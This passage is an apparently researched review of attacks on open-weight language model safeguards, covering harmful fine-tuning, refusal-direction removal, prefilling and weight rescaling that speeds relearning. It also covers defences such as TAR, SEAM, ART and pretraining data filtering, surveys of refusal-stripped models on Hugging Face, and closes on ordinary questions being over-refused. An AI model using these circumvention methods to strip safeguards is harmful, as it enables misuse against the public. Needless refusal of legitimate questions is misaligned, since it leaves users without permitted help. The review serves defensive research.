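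Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which changes to the weights a defence should withstand. They compare this to the rating of safes, where one certificate means only that a safe resists an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Within the stated limits, testers should design attacks for the particular defence, repeat them with different random choices and report the worst case. A defence with modest aims can still be useful, for example by keeping a business from accidentally removing refusals when it fine-tunes a model on its own data.

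### TamperBench and longer attacks

Hossain and colleagues used their TamperBench toolkit to test refusals in 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. They tampered with each model in nine ways: two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, one method that altered the model's activations, and six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, including training in other languages and training on examples built around a jailbreak. For each model and kind of tampering, an automatic search tried 40 configurations and kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lowered general ability by no more than 10%.

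Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74 out of 1, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. One of these was the ReFAT model, whose developers had not tested it against fine-tuning. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

Of the five defended models, the TAR model held up best, with a worst-case score 0.12 below that of the undefended model. But before any attack, it answered only about 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that difference came from answers in the wrong format. The 10% limit applies to each model's own starting score, so an attacker who broke the TAR model would have a much weaker model than one who broke the undefended model.

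Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three 8-billion-parameter models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two defences reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet average harmfulness after malicious attacks was at least 0.70. TAR lowered that average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

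Some of these defences were designed for weaker attacks, so Hossain and colleagues also tried a shorter attack in which only a small share of the data was harmful. After they tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, it lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama 3 8B. The strong version of the attack still produced scores of at least 0.82 on every defended model in that experiment. Such a defence might help a fine-tuning provider that limits the length of training and screens the data, but someone who has downloaded the weights can train without these restrictions.

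These results come from small models. In a preliminary test with fewer configurations, harmful fine-tuning raised Qwen3 32B to 0.86 and Llama 3 70B to 0.93, at least as high as their 8-billion-weight counterparts. TamperBench measured only refusals, so its results don't show how well models resist the recovery of lost knowledge.

*A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested six defences on four models, and harmfulness rose with continued training in all 72 runs. On Llama 3.1 at the highest training speed, the harmfulness of every defended model ended within 0.013 of the undefended model's. The paper concludes that current defences mostly delay malicious fine-tuning. A test that stops after a fixed number of steps can therefore make a delay look like lasting resistance.

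*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a different pattern for a newer defence, PATCHER, which simulates attacks during training and pushes the model in the directions where it is most vulnerable. As malicious fine-tuning continued, PATCHER's lead over other defences stayed about the same. The tests also included several kinds of attack adapted to PATCHER. The paper suggests that ordinary instruction data may interfere with PATCHER's safety training more than mathematics data does. Given how representation noising and TAR fared when outsiders tested them, PATCHER's lead needs independent testing too.

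### Attacks that need no training

TAR and SEAM defend a model against fine-tuning, but an attacker may only need to stop it from refusing. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried two ways of doing this without training. They removed the refusal direction from the weights, and they used prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

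They applied TAR and SEAM to several models themselves. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of harmful requests, before and after removal of the refusal direction.

| Model | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave little protection against removing the refusal direction, probably because this involves none of the training steps that trigger its self-destruction. The attacked SEAM model kept its general ability, scoring 61.5% on MMLU, down from 63.0%. Prefilling alone had a small effect on the 8B models, raising SEAM's rate on BeaverTails to 6% and TAR's to 9%.

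TAR resisted attacks better but reduced the model's general ability more. The TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU before any attack, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model. Kuo and colleagues think TAR suppresses harmful behavior more strongly because it trains against simulated attacks. They simulated shorter attacks in training than TAR's original developers did, so a full-strength version might behave differently.

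The rates also depend on how they counted success. They tried 96 variants of the removal on the 8B model and counted a request as answered if any variant produced a harmful answer. With a single variant, chosen in advance using other requests, the BeaverTails rate was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR. So SEAM is weak even without many tries, and TAR's rate on this test is even lower than with all 96 variants.

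TAR's advantage is less certain on other tests. The paper reports two HarmBench rates for the same TAR model, 33% in its main results and 77% in a later analysis of the number of variants, without explaining the difference. In another experiment, with a different judge, removing the refusal direction succeeded on 83% of BeaverTails requests against TAR and 99% against the undefended model. On the smaller Gemma 3 1B, the rates were 76% and 93%. Across these results, TAR helps somewhat, but the size of the benefit varies widely.

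Kuo and colleagues then proposed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which can be added to other defences. During training, ART repeatedly removes the refusal direction at the stage of the model where this makes harmful answers most likely. It then adjusts the original weights to make harmful answers less likely in the altered model, while training the unaltered model to refuse. On Gemma 3 1B, ART alone reduced the success rate of removal from 93% to 49%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%. Adding ART to SEAM reduced the success rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR reduced it from 76% to 55%.

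On Llama 3.1 8B, ART alone lowered the success rate of direction removal from 99% to 65% but left that of harmful fine-tuning unchanged at about 77%. Combining TAR and ART gave the lowest success rate for fine-tuning, 43%, but direction removal still succeeded on 67% of requests, and an attacker can choose whichever method works better. These figures also come from the developers.

Other researchers reached a similar conclusion in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested Qwen3.5 9B, a small model whose developers built safety into its pre-training, and a version of Llama 3.2 1B with a self-destructive safeguard. They attacked the models with malicious system prompts combined with prefilling, and separately by ablating refusals. Harmful responses increased substantially, even though some of the safeguards were designed to resist fine-tuning.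 They recommend testing a model against changes to its prompts, activations and weights before release.

### Claimed and observed resistance

Casper and colleagues report a gap between claimed and observed resistance, part of which comes from a difference in units. The claims of thousands or tens of thousands are in training examples, while the several hundred seen in outside tests is in training steps, each of which usually processes a batch of examples. With 32 examples per batch, 10,000 examples make about 310 steps.

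The rest of the gap between claimed and independently tested resistance is real. TAR's developers claimed it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but Qi and colleagues broke it with 1,000. Casper and colleagues add that longer-lasting defences tend to damage general knowledge and fluency, as TAR did.

Even a defence that lasted for thousands of fine-tuning steps might not deter many people. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length could take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable harmful examples may be harder than paying for the computing, but they consider it unclear whether this would stop anyone. Experiments with a single training prompt suggest that it would not, at least for removing refusals.

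### Why resistance is a cost

Researchers have also studied whether a defence could come with a mathematical guarantee. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define what such a guarantee would have to say. Rosati also led the work on representation noising. Let θ be the released weights, and let τ(θ, A) be the number of updates that an attack A needs before the model's loss on the attacker's examples falls to a chosen threshold. A guarantee is a number B, calculated from some property of the released model, such that

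B ≤ τ(θ, A) for every attack A in a stated class.

The class of attacks is essential to this definition because a proof that covers one training method gives no assurance about another, or about ablation, which uses no training updates.

B can't be infinite if the attacker can use any method, because someone who has the weights can replace them with those of a model that shows the unwanted behavior. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so practical defences can only make harmful fine-tuning burdensome.

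The effort needed to defeat tamper resistance is at most that of training a new model, because an attacker can ignore the released weights and train from random ones on suitable data. This limit applies to both refusals and knowledge, but it assumes that the attacker has the data, hardware and skill to train a model of similar ability. Few people have these for a large model, so the limit is too high to be a useful estimate of the effort real attacks need, and a defence could still be hard to break without being unbreakable.

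The practical limit is usually lower for refusals. If a developer has also published the model as it was before refusal training, an attacker can start there and only has to teach it to follow instructions. Using another developer's model with similar abilities and weaker refusals may take even less work. A safeguard on one open-weight model can't force an attacker to do more work than the easiest adequate substitute requires.

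Rosati and colleagues ran a small experiment comparing recovery of an erased ability with learning it from scratch. They trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, on a task and then trained it to forget the task. Relearning the task took 252 updates on average, while a model starting from random weights had not learned it after 1,000. A pre-trained copy that had never been trained on the task learned it in 75, but the comparison isn't clean because that copy was worse than the erased model at other work. Erasing the task did slow relearning, but an attacker starting from the erased model would still need far fewer updates than one starting from random weights.

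### Limits on slowing the attacker's learning

Some defences try to slow learning directly, by choosing weights that give the same answers as before but are awkward to train. A simplified case shows how this could work. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and the attacker's loss is

L = ½(u − 1)² + ½ · 10,000 · (v − 1)².

The loss rises gently as u moves away from 1 and very steeply as v does. Each update of step size η multiplies u's distance from 1 by (1 − η) and v's distance by (1 − 10,000η). If η is more than 0.0002, the second factor is below −1, so v overshoots further with every update and training fails. If η is 0.0002 or less, each update closes at most 0.02% of u's remaining distance, so halving that distance takes at least about 3,500 updates. A defender who could give a model such a lopsided loss would greatly slow the attack.

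An attacker can avoid the delay by using a different step size for each weight. With a step size of 1 for u and 0.0001 for v, both weights reach their targets in a single update.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), also led by Rosati, studies the limits of defences that control how quickly an attacker's training converges. According to the paper, these limits may narrow the range of workable safeguards for open-weight models, and cryptographic methods and changes to a model's architecture are more promising directions. The two-weight example would apply equally to refusals and knowledge, because it holds whatever the attacker is trying to teach. The example covers only attacks that train the model step by step.

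### Removing information does not guarantee resistance

Rosati and colleagues show in their October 2026 paper that completely removing information from a model's weights does not guarantee slow relearning. A model can relearn something quickly when the information is still hidden in its weights, so developers might try to remove it completely, either by leaving dangerous text out of pre-training or by using better unlearning (training a model to lose knowledge it has already acquired).

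They use mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity tells you nothing about another. For data filtering, they consider the mutual information between the excluded harmful data and the final weights, and for unlearning, between the model's internal representation of a question and the correct answer. In both cases, they construct a model where the mutual information is exactly zero but one update is enough to learn the task.

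A slightly extended version of their example shows why. Let a model have two weights, a and b, and give the output abx for an input x, which is either 1 or −1. The correct answer is x itself, so the attacker wants ab to equal 1. The loss is

L = ½(ab − 1)².

If a is 0, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the correct answer, whatever b is. One update with a step size of 1 then adds b to a and leaves b unchanged. The outcome depends entirely on b:

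| Released weights (a, b) | Output before the attack | Weights after one update | Output after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | x |
| (0, 0.1) | 0 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.01x |
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The three models can't be told apart by their outputs. But after one update, the first has learned the task perfectly and the second has barely begun to learn it, while the third can never learn it this way. Mutual information is zero in all three, so a defender can't use it to determine which model has been released.

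An attacker can also turn the second model into the first. Multiplying b by 10 and dividing a by 10 leaves the product ab, and therefore every answer, unchanged. Here a stays 0 and b becomes 1. Large language models have many more weights, but some can be rescaled against one another in the same way. A guarantee that depends only on the information in a model must hold for its fastest-learning version, so it cannot exceed the number of updates that version needs.

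Rosati and colleagues tested this on only one of their erased BERT-Tiny models. Rescaling reduced the number of updates the model needed to recover the lost task from 280 to 25, without changing its answers or internal representations.

They also tested two models with 6.9 billion weights from earlier work on filtering by O'Brien and colleagues, one pre-trained on unfiltered data and the other on data with text about biological threats removed. They ran the same fine-tuning attack, 293 updates on biosecurity questions, on each model in its original form and after rescaling that left its answers unchanged. The table gives averages over three runs.

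| Model | Accuracy on the attacker's training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling the filtered model removed its disadvantage on the training questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it score lower than the filtered model on new questions. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the filtered model's apparent resistance came from how its weights were scaled.

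The results on new questions support a weaker conclusion. The rescaled filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one, a difference that matters more to someone who wants answers to questions outside the training set. The gap may be due to chance, since each model had only three runs and results varied by several points between runs. The attack was also short and used a single basic training method, so these results don't show what would happen over thousands of updates.

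The order of training can also change how quickly a model relearns something. Rosati and colleagues showed a language model with 160 million weights the same material at different points in training. The later the material came, the faster the model tended to relearn it. In a simplified mathematical version, the order changes only the relearning time, not the amount of information left in the weights.

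The October result mainly concerns methods that try to keep knowledge out of a model, such as filtering and unlearning, because refusal training doesn't try to remove the information that a harmful answer needs. Its proof rules out only a universal guarantee based on information alone. Filtering or unlearning could still make a particular model slower to attack, and a defender could try to prove that by adding assumptions about how the attacker trains it. Filtering also still helps before any attack, because a model can't recall facts it never learned.

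## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals works because the model can still do what it was trained to refuse. Instead of relying on refusals alone, a developer can try to keep the model from learning dangerous abilities, usually by removing text about a dangerous subject from the training data before pre-training.

| Approach | When the developer acts | What the released model still contains | What an attacker has to do |
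|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | After pre-training | The knowledge | Make the model willing to answer |
| Unlearning | After pre-training, in most methods | Usually traces of the knowledge | Bring the knowledge back, sometimes with harmless fine-tuning |
| Filtering | Before pre-training | Related general knowledge | Teach the missing material, or put it in the prompt |

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, separate willingness from ability. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as

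compliance rate × accuracy,

where the compliance rate is the share of dangerous requests the model answers. Accuracy is its score on harmless stand-in questions like those used to test TAR. They take whichever of the letters A to D the model finds most probable, so a refusal can't hide what it knows.

Suppose a model complies with 5% of dangerous requests and correctly answers 70% of the stand-in questions. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.035. If someone removes its refusals and it then complies with 95% of the requests, the product rises to 0.67. A model that never learned the subject would get about 25% of the questions right by guessing, so the same change would raise its product to only 0.24. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap between a model with safeguards and the same model without them widened with model size in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, presumably because larger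 models know more.

Unlearning is also meant to lower accuracy, but it often leaves the knowledge recoverable. We would expect this from the wrapper account, and independent tests of TAR showed it.

### Pre-training models on filtered text

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025) compared models pre-trained from scratch with and without text about dangerous biology. The researchers measured the models' knowledge of the subject with proxy questions.

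Their filter has two stages. A language model first listed key terms from about 24,000 documents on the target subject, and a word search then looked for those terms throughout the training data. About 92% of the documents passed this search and needed no further check. A small classifier then read the remaining 8% or so and removed the documents that were actually about the subject. Because the classifier read so few documents, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

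For their strictest model, O'Brien and colleagues removed every document that the word search had caught, without using the classifier. This filtered out 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage with more specialised text. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 5.0% of the documents there. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). A comparison model of the same size trained on the unfiltered text.

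The standard biology questions were a poor measure of knowledge because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others.

In that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple choice, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations on a chosen subject. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general knowledge or common-sense reasoning, but warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

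The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. The main exception to the filtered models' resistance was an attack on the activations, which worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but not in the other version of the test.

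O'Brien and colleagues do not claim that 10,000 steps is a lot. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They also expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing. The harmless stand-in documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous collection might be harder to assemble. The later finding that rescaling these models' weights speeds up relearning is another reason not to treat 10,000 steps as a guaranteed minimum.

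*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argues that a downstream user cannot reactivate an ability the model never learned. But a skilled user can still teach the model that ability and publish the result for everyone else, as with models whose refusals have been removed.

### Supplying the missing information in the prompt

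A model trained on filtered data can still use a fact that its user gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. With the summary, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one performed well.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail to answer questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But none of the models, whatever their combination of defences, withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with a summary supplied in the prompt.

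O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little when a person can search for the information, since that person could read it directly. This argument is less convincing when the user needs help choosing and combining many sources than when one document contains the whole answer. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model without the background knowledge may also use a search tool less well. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

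O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace the filtered knowledge with misinformation. They had a language model rewrite the biology documents with errors and mixed the results into the last stage of training. This brought no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' biology scores. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

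### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents discards harmless text and can still miss short unwanted passages. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. They therefore trained a classifier to mark individual tokens for filtering. During pre-training, they either left the marked tokens out of the loss or replaced them with a placeholder.

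They filtered out medical knowledge, which is harmless but easy to test, and tried to preserve neighbouring subjects such as biology. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, and filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. After training on multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, with a slight loss in biology and none in more distant subjects.

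The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model had learned, which is different from how hard it is to teach. Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their largest models on medical text. To catch up with the unfiltered model, the model with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as one treated with unlearning, while the model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, though the two teams used different unlearning methods, subjects and model sizes. Whichever defence Rathi and Radford used, larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover the subject, relative to the computing used in pre-training.

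A developer can filter the training data and still train the model to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with placeholders refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The model trained on filtered documents refused other questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the placeholder model learned to recognise unfamiliar words, which is enough to refuse a whole subject. The filtered models had more trouble telling apart parts of medicine, such as neurology and infectious disease.

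In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with unlearning during pre-training. Between ordinary updates on filtered text, they trained the model to become worse at predicting medical text. Their one-billion-weight model needed more than 20 times as much medical fine-tuning as one trained with filtering alone before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. There is a trade-off between this suppression and how well the model predicts the text it is supposed to learn, but the trade-off improved with model size. The experiment again used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the model was much smaller than current commercial ones.

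The evidence for filtering is weaker for models of genetic or protein sequences than for language models. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect organisms such as animals and plants, and ESM3-open's left out many viral proteins. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that attackers may still be able to recover harmful abilities from filtered models. Without any fine-tuning, a simple probe on Evo 2's activations predicted the effects of mutations and the virulence of viruses about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes whether the resistance seen in ordinary language models carries over as an open question. One possible reason for the difference is that a sequence model can learn general biological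 patterns from the organisms left in its data and apply them to the missing ones.

### OpenAI's test of the worst case

Developers can measure what a model could do without its refusals by removing them before release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

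Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on practice puzzles from hacking competitions. OpenAI's policy calls a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The researchers compared their versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below that level.

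The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It was strong on written questions but did not match human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. The hacking training helped very little. In simulated computer networks, neither the altered model nor o3 completed any task without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute many of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early.

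They also compared gpt-oss-120b with three open-weight models that were already available, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of them matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b. They did not fine-tune these other models for harm, so the comparison understates what an attacker could get from them. That makes it more likely that the release added little to what attackers already had. The comparison doesn't show that the existing level of capability was safe, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps could eventually take open-weight models past a dangerous threshold.

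The test was also a rough check on filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the model's pre-training data and roughly halved the amount of several other kinds of biology text. Yet gpt-oss-120b did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made the same reduction. Halving the text on a subject is much milder than removing it, since a model may learn the same facts from what remains. Casper and colleagues suggest that how well filtering works depends on how developers do it, and complain that developers often don't publish how much they removed.

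A failed attempt to train a model to a dangerous level gives only a lower limit on what the model can do, because a better attempt might succeed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and their tools simple, and that restoring the filtered documents might have made the model more capable. Most of their tests also used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. But few attackers have OpenAI's training methods, so the result helps show what most could do at the time. Because the weights remain public, attackers may be able to do more as those methods improve and spread.

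According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model had not reached "High" in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Three outside reviewers (the evaluation organisation METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) examined the method but had no say in that conclusion. They saw a draft paper and some unpublished details, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent.

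Few other developers seem to have published anything similar. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was still the only leading open-weight model with such a test reported before release. Tse and colleagues say that worst-case fine-tuning should be required before an open release. They report that GLM-5.3 went first to vetted security partners and then to a wider group, with the full weights published only after safety evaluations, but they don't say whether those evaluations included fine-tuning the model for harm.

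### Prohibitions that filtering cannot replace

Filtering suits precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast such knowledge with propensities, which are general tendencies such as producing abuse or trying to comply with harmful requests. Other researchers trained models on text without toxic material, and after safety training these models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked one such family of models by fine-tuning, the filtered versions were not consistently more resistant.

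After those earlier experiments, the researchers suggested that a model may need to have seen bad behavior to recognise and avoid it. A more basic difficulty is that many prohibited acts require no special knowledge. A fake email from a bank is mostly an ordinary business email with a false sender. Someone who wants to harass a neighbour needs only the neighbour's name and a model that can write an unpleasant letter. To make a model unable to do these things, a developer would have to remove so much ordinary language and knowledge of people that the model would be useless for legitimate writing.

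Filtering can also fail when the subject removed is too narrow. Casper and colleagues conclude from the existing experiments that removing an entire field of science or engineering can be a durable safeguard, but removing a niche scientific topic is not. A model that knows the surrounding field may be able to work out or quickly learn what is missing. But removing the whole field also makes the model less useful to doctors, students and vaccine researchers. O'Brien and colleagues mention that a company that keeps its weights private could give trusted users a separate database of the missing material. The developer of an open-weight model can't control who gets such a database.

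Filtering is hardest in computer security because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge. Someone repairing a program has to understand how an intruder could exploit the fault. Tse and colleagues count the ability to run a model privately for this work among the main benefits of open weights. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without weakening defence.

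## Refusal-stripped models in public circulation

People have already published thousands of models with their refusals removed, so someone who wants one rarely has to alter a model themselves. Most are on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models. The AI security company 10a Labs published the most recent survey of these uploads, *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, in September 2026.

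### Three counts of altered models

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models with their refusals removed, using 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and checking everything from 15 accounts it already knew for such models. It found 17,727 candidate repositories, dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 sorted them and rejected 30.3% as false matches. Of the remaining 12,360 repositories, 3,471 contained an original altered model, whose refusals someone had deliberately removed by fine-tuning, removing the refusal direction or a similar method. Another 8,164 contained compressed copies of altered models, 547 contained merges, which blend the weights of several models, and 178 contained malicious datasets.

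Compression stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. In the survey, 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion weights, the range that suits home computers best.

Until November 2025, people published about 89 original altered models a month. The rate rose to about 338 after a program that automates the alteration came into use. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May, also reports an increase, from about 600 models on Hugging Face with the refusal direction removed in 2024 to over 6,000 by the time of the report.

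*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, an earlier study of cybercrime by Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), used more than keywords to identify models, because a model's page often doesn't mention refusals but may name its parent model and training data. Lin and colleagues linked 17,104 models to their parent models and datasets, labelled a small part of this network and trained a classifier to infer the rest. The classifier identified 11,598 models without proper safeguards as of July 2025. The number added each month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

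Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, used a keyword search and found a lower figure. The three counts cover different things and overlap heavily, so adding them would count many models more than once.

| Study | Collected up to | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Early March 2026 | 12,360 | Altered models, compressed copies, merges and datasets published since January 2024 |
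| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Altered models and copies, plus some models that never had refusal training |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories that matched keywords for removed safeguards or role-play |

### How copying keeps models available

10a Labs argues that refusal-stripped models stay available mainly because people copy them. At least 1,055 accounts published original altered models, and 61% of those accounts published only one. A largely separate group of at least 1,011 accounts compressed and re-uploaded the models, making an average of 2.4 copies of each original. If Hugging Face deletes an original, the copies stay up under other accounts, and some are also on other sites. Other people had made about 1,800 compressed copies of one publisher's 192 models, so removing that publisher would leave most of the files in place.

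Copying also makes the models easier to use. On GitHub, a site for sharing software, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that integrate or recommend an altered model, or use one by default. Developers created about 30 of these a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, before the automated program had multiplied the number of altered models. It coincided with the growth of a registry that makes compressed models easy to install, and 43% of the applications mention that registry in their instructions. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the registry caused the increase.

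The average of 2.4 copies is misleading for a typical model because the publisher with 192 originals accounts for more than a fifth of all the compressed copies. Without that publisher, the average falls to about 1.9. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, so a hosting site could reduce the supply considerably by acting against a few accounts. 10a Labs calls this the narrowest point in the supply.

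An account responsible for 936 of the compressed copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face. According to 10a Labs, copies of its models still exist elsewhere. The survey stopped collecting data before the account disappeared, so it does not show how many of those models remain available.

### Moderation by hosting sites

Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face did not screen uploads for missing safeguards and acted only when users reported a model. It had flagged 1,916 of the 11,598 models (16.52%) as breaking its content policy. Each flagged model's page had a label warning that the model was not for all audiences.

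The low share partly reflects slow moderation, but it also depends on which models a site chooses to restrict. According to the NPR report, hosting sites can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. A model that simply doesn't refuse may not fit that description. GitHub allows code that people could misuse, on the grounds that it has "educational value and provides a net benefit to the security community", as quoted in a May 2026 client note from the law firm Akerman.

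Action by one site also has limited effect because many of the models are hosted elsewhere too. Lin and colleagues found a third of the models they studied, 3,826, on at least one of five hosting sites besides Hugging Face. They reported their findings to all six sites, and two of the smaller ones promised improvements. The developer of one refusal-removal tool told NPR that he was working to keep the tool available even if sites take altered models down.

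In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (July 2026), Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, proposes requiring companies that run models for paying customers to check who is using altered ones on a large scale. This could work for models too big for a home computer, but it would not reach someone running a small model on a laptop.

### What the counts can and cannot show

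The counts are good evidence that removing refusals has become a common hobby and that altered models are easy to find, but much weaker evidence of how many different models exist, how many people use them and what harm results.

Repository counts overstate the number of distinct models. Compressed copies make up two thirds of the repositories in the 10a Labs survey and about three quarters of Lin and colleagues' models. The 3,471 originals probably include near-duplicates too, because several people can alter the same release in nearly the same way. 10a Labs did not have a person check GPT-5's sorting, so its error rate is unknown.

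Downloads are a poor measure of use. Someone who runs a model on a new rented computer each day may download it again every time, and Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user. But the site also can't count copies that people share elsewhere. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads across the repositories he studied, compared with 38.4 million for a single ordinary Alibaba model at the time.

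Some of the downloads are of unaltered models. The most popular entry in Lin and colleagues' list is a base model that its developer released without safeguards. It has almost 20 million downloads, about a ninth of the study's total.

The counts also don't measure how far refusals were removed, since they rely mostly on what publishers write about their models. Sokhansanj therefore tested 20 altered models on 50 unsafe requests. The altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, against 19.2% for five unaltered models. 10a Labs cites an earlier version of his paper, which gave 74.1% for the altered models.

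Lin and colleagues sampled 84 models from their list and found that, on average, these answered 69.29% of harmful requests without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 23.12% for 22 models with safeguards. Phrase matching is a crude way to detect refusals, but the results suggest that a typical published model still declines some requests. However, Hadley reports that two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of his organisation's requests about terrorism.

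### Reasons people give

Of the models Lin and colleagues found, publishers advertised 5,056 for uncensored answers in general, 3,446 for erotic or other adult role-play, and 1,390 for professional tasks such as programming, medicine and computer security. Ordinary questions in these fields can sound dangerous and trigger a refusal, for example when a nurse needs to know what dose of a drug is fatal.

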